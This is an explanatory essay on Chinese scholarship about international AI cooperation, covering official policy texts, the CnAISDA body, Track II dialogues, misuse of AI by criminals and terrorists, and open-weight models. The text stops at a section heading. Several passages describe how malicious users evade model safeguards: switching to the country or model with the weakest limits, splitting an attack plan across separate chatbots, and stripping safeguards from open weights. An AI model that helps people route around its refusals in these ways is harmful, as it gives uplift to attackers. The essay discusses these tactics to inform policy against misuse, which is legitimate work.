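# Chinese Scholarship on International AI Cooperation: Preventing Misuse, Shared Rules, Monitoring and Emergency Response

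## Who writes about AI cooperation in China, and under what official policy

Researchers in China who write about international AI cooperation ask how countries could manage the dangers of artificial intelligence together. Most of their work dates from 2023 or later and deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day and the systems built on them. They mainly propose keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists, agreeing on common rules, monitoring what AI systems can do, and warning and helping other countries when something goes wrong. They work at universities, state research institutes, foreign-policy think tanks and AI laboratories. Many write with foreign colleagues, or alongside Chinese companies and organizations with ties to the state. Phrases from earlier government statements appear throughout their proposals, though some of those phrases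 may have started with the scholars.

### The official texts

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, held roughly every six weeks, an outside expert lectures, in this case Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and then Xi Jinping speaks. According to the state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked officials to build systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", in the official English translation in China Daily (2025). Much of the later writing uses the vocabulary of that phrase.

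Monitoring here means testing and observing what AI systems can do. Early warning means watching continuously for signs that a risk is approaching a level that calls for action. Emergency response covers what authorities and companies do once harm has begun. Xinhua's summary doesn't define these terms, name a responsible agency or give a date, and the sentence that mentions them appears in a single paragraph of a text mostly about chips, software, data and industrial policy. That sentence is about China, while the next paragraph, on international cooperation, covers helping poorer countries build capacity and aligning strategies, rules and technical standards. Scholars who propose that countries monitor and warn together are therefore extending the April text, even if they imply that they are following it.

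ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judged the wording much more specific than earlier policy statements, such as the party's 2024 call for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". But the words were older. In *科技安全风险监测预警体系构建研究* ("Building a monitoring and early-warning system for technology security risks"), Liu Xiaofeng, Hu Gaoqiang and colleagues (2024) had already designed such a system, with indicators and an emergency-response mechanism. Their system mainly addressed geopolitical rivalry, dependence on foreign technology and shortages of talent, though misapplied technology was also among the risks. So an author who writes of "monitoring and early warning" may be echoing Xi or just using the ordinary language of Chinese security administration.

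The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can be translated as either "safety" or "security", as explained in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy. An article on AI *anquan* may therefore concern a model that escapes human control, a data leak, or content the censors forbid.

The main official statements on international cooperation are two longer documents. Xi announced one of them, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas investment programme (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). This was two weeks before Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 23 October, China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General.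 The headings on the letter included the convention against biological weapons and the criminal use of communications technology (China's mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), Beijing asks governments to act together against misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. These are all non-state actors, meaning they do not act for a government. Misuse is deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as opposed to an accident or a system acting outside its instructions. Beijing also wants a testing system based on risk grading, which sorts AI systems into levels of severity that trigger different duties. It supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

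Much of the rest of the Initiative concerns sovereignty and access. Beijing objects to "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", and asks developers to make AI publicly available on open-source terms. This last request is in tension with the demand about terrorists, because anyone, including criminals, can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The Initiative does not explain how to reconcile the two aims.

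The second document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of its thirteen points are about industry, infrastructure, data and energy. Point 10, on safety, calls for a risk testing and evaluation system, information sharing on AI risks and threats, and emergency response. The Politburo session three months earlier used the same terms, but this plan is addressed to other countries. Point 12 includes platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, under which one country would accept another's test results, but as part of help for developing countries. Point 11 backs the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

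The Action Plan does not specify who would share information with whom, how serious an event would have to be before it was reported, or how quickly a government would have to report it. It also does not provide for verification, in which outsiders check that a company or state keeps its commitments. These gaps leave scholars a lot of room to propose an incident channel, an agreed line and procedure for governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, with little risk of contradicting official policy.

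Xi used the April 2025 formula again on 17 July 2026, this time in a public speech to foreign leaders. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he paired it with the prevention of "abuses and malicious use" and with human control. Shortly before the speech, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Fortune (2026).

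### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The body that represents Chinese safety research abroad was founded after the Initiative was launched and after most of the scholars' own dialogues with foreigners had begun. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which are government organisations that test advanced models and study their risks. Others followed, and a year later an international network of ten members held its first meeting in San Francisco. China was not a member, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions.

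*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese-language media reports and party documents to reconstruct how the institute was formed. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of creating a national institute. In July the party leadership endorsed AI safety supervision as a goal. Over the following months, amid rumours, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes and websites that looked like bids for the role. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between the rival groups.

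The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) gives the eight founders:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research organisations;
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation;
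- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank linked to the industry ministry;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the same ministry.

Most of these were already doing safety-related work. Elmgren and Guest had described them before CnAISDA existed, in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of government-linked bodies for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The exception is the last on the list, an industrial-development body that has mainly run industry associations, such as the one for semiconductors. Singer and his co-authors wonder whether it was included to argue for development against the safety-focused members. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is not on the list, although its director, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's named experts.

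CnAISDA represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by Singer, Elmgren and Guest later in 2025, still found no dedicated staff, no separate budget and no Chinese-language website. It also reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. In July 2026 CnAISDA brought more than 70 people to a closed workshop in Shanghai, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed test methods and mutual recognition of standards. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, opened the workshop by naming misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI.

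CnAISDA's launch document, which Singer and his co-authors reprint in English and Chinese, differs between the two languages. The English version proposes that scientists and governments agree on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system may have or show, and "set early warning thresholds" for systems that could bring catastrophe. The Chinese version keeps the red lines but replaces the thresholds with 进行预警, "give early warning". A threshold is a test result or measurement that obliges somebody to act, whereas a warning need not involve a measurement or an obligation. Only the English text therefore supports citing CnAISDA as a supporter of thresholds.

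ChinaTalk noted that the Politburo's wording in April 2025 resembled documents CnAISDA had distributed in Paris two months earlier, and Singer and his co-authors also think the group may have influenced Xi. This is plausible, but the evidence is similar wording and close timing, and China's UN ambassador had called for "risk warning and response mechanisms" for AI as early as July 2023.

### The other authors and their specialities

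**Security-studies centres** write most about misuse, crises and relations with the United States. The best known is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. It works mainly through Track II dialogues, which are regular talks between experts of two countries who do not negotiate for their governments. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026) count fourteen rounds with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019 in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"). Each side has published three reports on what it means by particular AI terms. A second collection, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security") (Lu Chuanying, Xiao Qian and colleagues, 2026), grew out of talks in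 Munich in February 2026 with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict-mediation organisation. Its six signed essays discuss how non-state actors might misuse AI and what states could do about it.

University scholars of international relations write the theoretical work. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), argues that "competition or cooperation" is too crude a choice. Qi, an associate professor at Peking University and a contributor to the six-author CISS collection on misuse, classifies AI issues by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. Military deployment, critical infrastructure and sensitive data rank as high risk, and commercial services rank lower. Technical faults are easier to recognise than slow, indirect effects of complex interactions. He derives four kinds of relationship from these two properties: regulatory prevention,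 joint development, arms-race confrontation and cautious isolation. He applies them to five cases, including nuclear risk control and the race in language models. He also expects friction because countries that rate the same risk differently will differ in how willing they are to cooperate.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), criticise the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that many advocates of cooperation favour. They argue that the two technologies differ in their technical properties and in how their effects spread, and that today's world, unlike that of the Cold War, has more than two powers that matter. Yao and other eminent Chinese scientists have endorsed the analogy. At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, they joined Western colleagues in a statement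 that cited Cold War coordination to avert nuclear catastrophe as the precedent for AI. Chinese experts who favour cooperation therefore disagree on which model to copy.

**Think tanks** cover a wider range of topics, often closer to the official agenda. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* appears under the names of fifteen institutions, including the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, CAICT and the People's Public Security University. It covers documents up to 2024, including version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and leaves out military AI. Its ten "key issues" include sovereignty, content, data, intellectual property and the gap between rich and poor countries. It gives half a sentence to how AI might help with chemical or biological weapons.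 *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), by Yao Xu, Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), tracks developments since the Action Plan.

A separate literature covers military questions. For example, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) examine American military AI in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("How American military AI affects China–US strategic stability"), which is on the website of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS). They blame the United States for pushing AI towards nuclear weapons and recommend that China strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while seeking common rules.

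**Safety researchers** test models. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Beijing-AISI does similar work for the capital. CAICT runs assessments that companies register for, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes.

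**The World Internet Conference (WIC)** publishes collective reports through its AI safety programme. According to a note beside the text of China Daily's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), six organisations founded the WIC in Beijing in July 2022 as an international body: the mobile operators' association GSMA, China's national computer emergency team, the agency that manages China's internet addresses, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Zhejiang Lab. WIC reports are therefore joint work by experts, firms and state-linked agencies. Jiang (2026), in *New initiative advocates for global AI governance*, also reports a shared text from sixteen scientific societies.

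### How to read these texts

Signed journal articles come closest to personal scholarship. Qi thanks anonymous reviewers and takes sole responsibility for the text, as is customary, and so do Su and Jia. State funding is still common. Su and Jia declare a grant from the national social science fund, and Ding and Jiang declare one from the city of Shanghai. Grants probably influence which questions people ask, but they don't fix the conclusions, as Su and Jia's disagreement with the nuclear analogy shows.

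Some articles in academic journals explain official policy. One example is *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's solution for global AI safety governance and its strategic practice"), by Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025) of a university School of Marxism. It arranges Beijing's positions under four headings (common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security), the same four adjectives that open the Global AI Governance Initiative. Such an article is good evidence of what the doctrine is but almost no evidence of whether it would work.

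Consensus reports need a different kind of caution. A report issued by fifteen institutions, or by a mix of companies and agencies, contains only what none of them refused to sign. A proposal that appears in such a report is politically safe in China, but the absence of a topic is weak evidence of what any one contributor thinks.

Almost all the authors are close to officials. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. University presidents are generally party officials. Yao Xu of Fudan explained Xi's Shanghai speech on state television the day after Xi gave it, as his own centre reports in CGAIG (2026). Singer and his co-authors describe academics as a main route by which ideas reach the leadership, so authors close to officials can influence policy as well as follow it.

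It is harder to judge whether authors who agree with policy believe what they write. The best evidence comes from those who go further than policy requires. Yao told the 2024 Shanghai conference that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has warned the UN Security Council of human extinction and signed an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments. Neither position appeared in any official text, and both men spoke under their own names. Fu Ying's defence of open-source models is weaker evidence of conviction. She argued, against the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, that openness makes problems easier to detect. She may well believe this, but the argument also suits China, whose companies lead in open models.

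Singer and his co-authors think the Chinese government backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while the experts seem sincerely worried. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, writing after Xi's 2026 speech, were divided or undecided about the leadership's motives. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but added that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of posture but could not tell if it was strategic or opportunistic. Conduct is a firmer test than speeches, and AI Frontiers found that, as of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

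*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is an early attempt to compare expert opinion in the two countries. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese sources for the term "artificial general intelligence", then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They collected public statements, giving priority to officials, senior academics and policy advisers, and used a similar method for the United States. They found that experts in both countries worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. The Chinese statements also included concern about content that offends "core socialist values", which had no counterpart in the American sample.

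The study describes its search as subjective, incomplete and limited to public statements. A bigger limit is that it looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so it shows that such views existed among prominent people in both countries but not how common they were. The Chinese evidence on cooperation is even thinner. Four of the five Chinese quotations are attributed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, and one of those four does not appear in the ministry's English text of the Initiative. Only the fifth comes from an individual scholar. The study remains useful as a record of 2024, before China had a counterpart to the safety institutes. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has the same selection problem. It is a list of encouraging quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns on the dangers of superhuman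 AI. It also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of this literature exists only in Chinese, but availability in English varies by type of publication. Official texts come out in English within days or weeks. Work for foreign partners often appears in both languages, like CISS's report on China and the United States, published in English as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Sometimes the English version comes first. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should advance AI safety together"), by Xiao Qian (2026), is a translation of her own article in *Foreign Policy*. The journal articles by Qi, by Su and Jia, by Ding and Jiang, and by Liu and Xu are all in Chinese, and so is the engineering work on warning systems, apart from an English abstract. People who read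 only English therefore see the version of the debate prepared for foreigners, and miss most of the theory, the internal disagreement and the harsher writing about the United States.

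## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors

Chinese scholars who want Beijing and Washington to work together on AI often suggest starting with preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, has called this the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation", beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. A rule aimed at third parties is appealing because both countries could sign it and keep developing their own AI.

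*AI risks from non-state actors* (Chan, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest exchange to come out of CISS's Track II dialogue with the Brookings Institution on this subject. It examines whether the Chinese and US governments could keep AI out of malicious hands. Kyle Chan of Brookings opens, and his colleague Michael O'Hanlon, Qi Haotian of Peking University and Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, reply.

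Brookings dates the essays 29 January 2026. CISS republished the two Chinese replies, in Chinese, on 24 March in *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), with four essays by other Chinese authors. Qi and Zheng therefore wrote before both the Munich talks that led to the rest of that collection and the May summit in Beijing, where, according to CISS, the two presidents agreed to launch government talks on AI.

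### Chan's proposals

Chan starts from "malicious uplift", meaning the extra capacity for harm that AI gives a person or group. AI can speed up and enlarge what a criminal already does, and give people abilities they never had. Chan lists seven kinds of misuse, from phishing and deepfakes to attack planning and small autonomous drones, and singles out biological weapons as particularly worrying. He looks to the United States and China because their companies build most of the leading models and they host the largest computing clusters.

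Chan wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on safety guidelines for releasing models. These would include limits on how models respond to requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons. Developers usually impose such limits by training a model to refuse, or by screening requests and answers. If only one country's companies did this, a malicious user could switch to a model from the other country. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage", which means seeking out the model or country with the weakest safeguards.

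He also proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse AI: what they did, examples of their prompts and the answers, their likely aims, and who they might be. If a gang asked an American chatbot about one half of an attack and a Chinese chatbot about the other, each company would see only a harmless-looking fragment. The plan would be clear only from their combined records. Companies do hold such records. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the American developer Anthropic has described misuse of its Claude models that included an "exploit foundry", which Chinese undergraduates ran to make tools for breaking into software.

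Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. He also proposes an emergency hotline for cases in which an attacker disguises the origin of an attack.

### Qi Haotian: the danger lies in combinations

Qi supports all of this but wants a more exact account of the danger. He divides it into five dimensions:

- how much AI adds to what the actor could already do;
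- how far automation increases the scale and speed of the harm;
- how hard it is to trace who acted, especially in cyber and information operations;
- whether AI joins up with another sensitive field, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous weapons;
- whether it meets weaknesses in ordinary regulation, such as poor police and court cooperation across borders or unclear duties for online platforms.

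In Qi's view, systemic danger comes from several of these acting together. An AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. A deepfake does limited damage alone, but it can destabilise a fragile country as part of a coordinated campaign. He therefore asks governments to look at "contextual risk" as well as "capability risk".

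Qi hints that if an attack needs several conditions at once, a government can prevent it by removing any one of them, without changing the model. It could, for example, inspect laboratories more strictly or make platforms answer police requests faster. A model's strength would then be a poor guide to how much harm it will cause, since an ordinary model in a badly policed place may do more damage than a stronger one elsewhere.

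The argument has two weak points. Qi supports the argument with examples but gives no way to weigh one dimension against another, so an official couldn't use it to rank two threats. A large enough gain in capability might also make up for the missing conditions. Chan worries about this in biology, where AI could help an attacker overcome practical obstacles that have so far protected the public.

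Qi then sets three conditions for cooperation to be feasible. It should be problem-oriented, dealing with specific uses such as AI-enabled intrusion into hospitals, banks or government systems, so that the two sides need not agree about political values. It should be incremental and modular, building trust through small, well-defined steps. And it should be compatible with development, so that rules against misuse don't hold back lawful innovation or raise barriers for poorer countries. He opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

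As first steps, Qi suggests that each country adopt baseline safeguards in parallel, such as limits on chemical and biological outputs. Regulators and research institutes would hold limited technical exchanges, and Track II experts would discuss scenarios. Parallel adoption is weaker than the joint guidelines Chan has in mind, but it does not require the two governments to negotiate and it exposes fewer secrets. Without some way to compare the two sets of safeguards, though, nobody would know whether they were equally strict, and a malicious user could still find the looser one.

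### Zheng Lefeng: what kept nuclear weapons from terrorists

Zheng considers how the world has kept nuclear weapons from terrorists and asks if the same methods would work for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deals mainly with states, but he argues that decades of practice under it also created indirect barriers for everyone else. He identifies three pillars:

- **Control of materials.** Governments guarded critical materials and technologies so closely that they were very hard to acquire.
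- **Duties on states.** Export controls, nuclear security conventions and national obligations made each government responsible for the institutions, companies and individuals in its jurisdiction.
- **A shared norm.** The major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists little room to operate.

Zheng doesn't think nuclear controls can be applied directly to AI. Models, computing power and data are spread across civilian businesses, often beyond effective government oversight. The same tools serve ordinary and harmful purposes, and companies sell them cheaply to anyone. Governments can't count copies of a model the way they can measure a stock of uranium. Zheng concludes that quantity limits and material controls will not work. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai also reject the nuclear comparison.

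Zheng's reasons count most strongly against controlling materials and much less against the other two pillars. A government can supervise a software company as well as a uranium plant, and a norm doesn't depend on scarce materials. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the UN Security Council imposed a general duty of the kind Zheng describes, requiring every state to act against non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Zheng comes close to this position when he suggests that the UN clarify what states must do to prevent AI misuse.

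Controls on materials may keep some value in biology, because someone who gets advice from a model still has to obtain physical supplies, a step with no close equivalent in a cyberattack. O'Hanlon favours screening people who seek access to advanced equipment for making genetic material. He also mentions "societal verification" of leading scientists, an arms-control term for relying on colleagues and the public to notice illicit work.

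O'Hanlon is less hopeful than the two Chinese authors about control in general. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He has greater doubts about the politics, because he expects controls to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and don't use these technologies against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for living together.

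This conflicts with Qi's first condition, which is to deal with narrow problems separately from politics. There is some evidence for both views. Zheng recalls that Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so agreement is possible during a rivalry. But he calls that agreement largely symbolic, and the first government talks on AI, held in Geneva six months earlier, led to nothing substantive.

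Zheng would focus restrictions on the most catastrophic uses of AI rather than on materials, through agreed safety standards for models, red lines for high-risk uses, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. He rejects "comprehensive technology denial regimes". His English and Chinese texts differ on what exactly to restrict. In English, he wants to limit non-state actors' access to the most dangerous "AI capabilities and enabling inputs", a phrase he does not define. In Chinese, he wants to restrict the most dangerous and least controllable ways of using AI, and does not mention inputs.

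The difference matters because limiting access requires someone to withhold a model, chip or service in advance, while limiting use can mean just banning certain acts and punishing people afterwards. A government that promotes the free release of AI models could therefore accept the Chinese wording much more easily than the English.

### How much AI helps attackers

All these proposals assume that AI helps people cause harm. The most careful Chinese discussion of the evidence is by Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, in the March collection. She draws on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through pre-release testing that new models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards. Evidence also grew that attackers were using AI in real cyber operations. Xiao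 notes that the report mostly describes possible routes to harm and gives few detailed cases of non-state actors following them.

She then describes two tests. In the first, OpenAI worked with outside academics to see how its GPT-4 model handled increasingly detailed questions about chemistry. Without safeguards, the model helped non-specialists understand complex processes faster than ordinary searching did, using only scattered public information. In the second, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held structured conversations with three models from 2024 and found that the models could give fairly accurate technical guidance on laboratory work with a dangerous virus.

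Both tests measured the quality of advice, but neither showed that a novice could carry it out. Xiao accepts that a model can help with planning but cannot perform or check real laboratory work. However, the tested models are now old, and newer ones are more capable. The RAND result also bears on the argument about openness. All three models gave the guidance, although only Meta's Llama was open-weight, so keeping the weights private was evidently not enough to prevent it.

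Evidence of actual misuse is stronger for fraud, hacking and propaganda. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental, and says it has not yet fundamentally changed terrorism. His best-documented example is a video with an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of an Islamic State branch circulated after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall.

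The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers a wider range of cases. A Chinese group wrote it, in a programme led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, with contributors from Chinese companies and foreign organisations. It counts misuse and crime among the three most pressing groups of risks. It cites an American police warning about cloned voices of senior officials, and tests in which models carried out multi-step attacks on practice networks with no active defenders. It also reports that an OECD monitor's count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. That count covers far more than deliberate misuse, and it can rise because press coverage changes, even if harm does not increase.

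### Police work and control of inputs

If safeguards cannot prevent all misuse, governments need ways to catch the people responsible. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and contributors from bodies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and CAICT point out that countries have no standard procedures for investigating AI abuse across borders, preserving evidence or helping each other's courts. They propose a network for sharing information on threats within existing international organisations. Countries would also standardise cross-border investigations and the preservation of electronic evidence, and later agree on joint monitoring and response.

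Common procedures matter because evidence about a single attack may be spread across several countries. A chatbot company may have the conversations, a cloud provider the server logs and a bank the payment records. Each may delete its records or store them in a form that a foreign court won't accept. Sun goes further and proposes combining communications data, money transfers, travel records and online behaviour to find the organisers of a plot, and cooperating more closely on extradition.

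According to Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese industry is exploring technical standards for describing threats to AI systems and sharing information about them. Foreign partners would need similar standards before they could exchange records automatically. But police cooperation reaches only the countries that take part. This is a serious gap because, as Lu Chuanying of Tongji University explains, malicious groups can base themselves where government is weak. Their attacks are hard to trace, so they have little fear of retaliation, and the states they attack suffer the consequences.

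The World Internet Conference also calls for international rules on computing power, data and open-source algorithms to reduce the risks of misuse "at their source", but doesn't say who could refuse these resources to whom. Elsewhere in the same 2025 document, Zeng and his co-authors call for the same resources to flow to countries that are behind in AI. The two aims are compatible only if suppliers can tell legitimate buyers from dangerous ones.

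Among Chinese authors, Sun comes closest to explaining how to keep dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors. He proposes that cloud companies check the backgrounds of customers who train large models on rented computers, an idea he takes from an American programme that approves trusted foreign buyers. He also proposes multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment. He thinks current controls mainly serve technological competition but still do something to keep unidentified users away from powerful models.

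This is an unusual position for a Chinese scholar, since Beijing objects to American export controls and the 2025 World Internet Conference document dismisses them as ineffective. His main example, the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, is also a poor fit. It covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted open ones, and the US Commerce Department abandoned it that May.

### Whether the two countries fear the same things

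Zheng bases his case for cooperation on "highly overlapping threat perceptions". He reasons that if both countries fear the same attackers, stopping them is a technical matter that involves little ideology. Chan also wrote in January of a shared national interest, but eight months later he gave a more complicated account.

In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times article, Chan (2026) expects China and the United States to agree that terrorists shouldn't be able to create viruses with AI. But he argues that Americans too often assume that China shares their worries. He says Chinese policymakers care most about political and social dangers, including deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give unwelcome answers about Taiwan, emotional dependence on AI, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. He adds that they and Chinese companies think AI capable of rapidly improving itself is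 still a long way off. However, he sees growing Chinese concern about cyberattacks and about systems that escape control.

China and the United States may fear different things when they discuss cyberattacks. According to Chan, the head of China's main security agency warned that critical infrastructure was now vulnerable to AI-led attacks by adversaries, and pointed to recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. This sounds much more like fear of the United States than of a criminal gang. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese AI systems as a serious and growing threat to US national security. Because each side sees danger in the other's models, an agreement about third parties is harder to separate from the rivalry than Zheng suggests.

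Official Chinese concern about AI-assisted weapons also seems narrower than the scholars'. China's white paper on arms control refers to "proliferation risks" from AI. But according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it links AI to dangerous chemicals and does not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. Xiao's concern about biological misuse may be better established among Track II experts than in government texts.

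Another difference is who counts as a non-state actor. Li Qiang uses the term in its broadest sense, to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists and hackers. His examples of threats to national security include groups that use AI to split the country or to influence elections and government decisions. The government may not share his definition, but it shows a risk in Chan's plan to exchange information about malicious users. An American company might willingly hand over a suspected bomber's name, but it would hesitate if China could use the same channel to ask about a Uyghur or Taiwanese activist.

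The two countries' fears overlap mainly on attacks that could kill large numbers of people and on some ordinary crime. This is enough to support the narrow projects that Qi recommends, but it is much weaker support for a general non-proliferation system.

### China's open-weight models

An agreement to restrict access also has to address the many Chinese companies that publish their models. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems that anyone can download. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, notes that such models are largely not covered by enforceable commitments against harmful use. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't see what they do with it, repair its safeguards or take it back. Beijing nevertheless encourages open-source AI, and Fu Ying has defended it.

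The Brookings essays barely address the problem of open weights. Qi mentions open-source tools in passing, and the other three contributors don't discuss the subject. Other Chinese texts propose answers.

Xiao thinks treating the issue as a choice between open and closed models is too simple. She acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that misuse becomes harder to trace, but argues that closed models can also be misused and that they concentrate power in a few large companies. She wants developers to decide which capabilities to publish and outside experts to test models before release. Developers could release a model in stages, first to researchers, then to a limited group, then more widely, and delay publishing the weights until safety research catches up. Cloud companies and platforms would provide further checks. She describes this approach as an emerging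 international consensus but doesn't say who has joined it.

Xiao suggests, for example, that general reasoning and programming help could be open, while models with proven chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities, or with advanced skill at deception, should face restrictions. But a model that is good at finding software errors can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, so Xiao's dividing line would probably leave the ability most useful for cyberattacks on the open side.

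Sun says governments should restrain their own open-source companies and make them responsible for a model after its release. He suggests the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI for common standards, although China belongs to neither. Lu goes furthest, proposing a binding convention with minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models. His precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, and he would copy its regular reviews and its funding for countries that need help. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Lu offers no equivalent, and it is hard to imagine one for open-source models because anyone can copy the files.

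In its 2026 proposals, the World Internet Conference recommends releasing open models in phases according to their capabilities and potential for misuse, with restrictions on use, safety tools, and records of how others use and redistribute them. Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed to the document, and both belong to companies that publish open-weight models, so the recommendation comes partly from companies it would affect. It is voluntary, however, and a company that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. The World Internet Conference also says that responsibility should follow actual control over a model, but most of that control passes to whoever downloads a copy, who may be a criminal.

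### A bank robbery with a downloaded model

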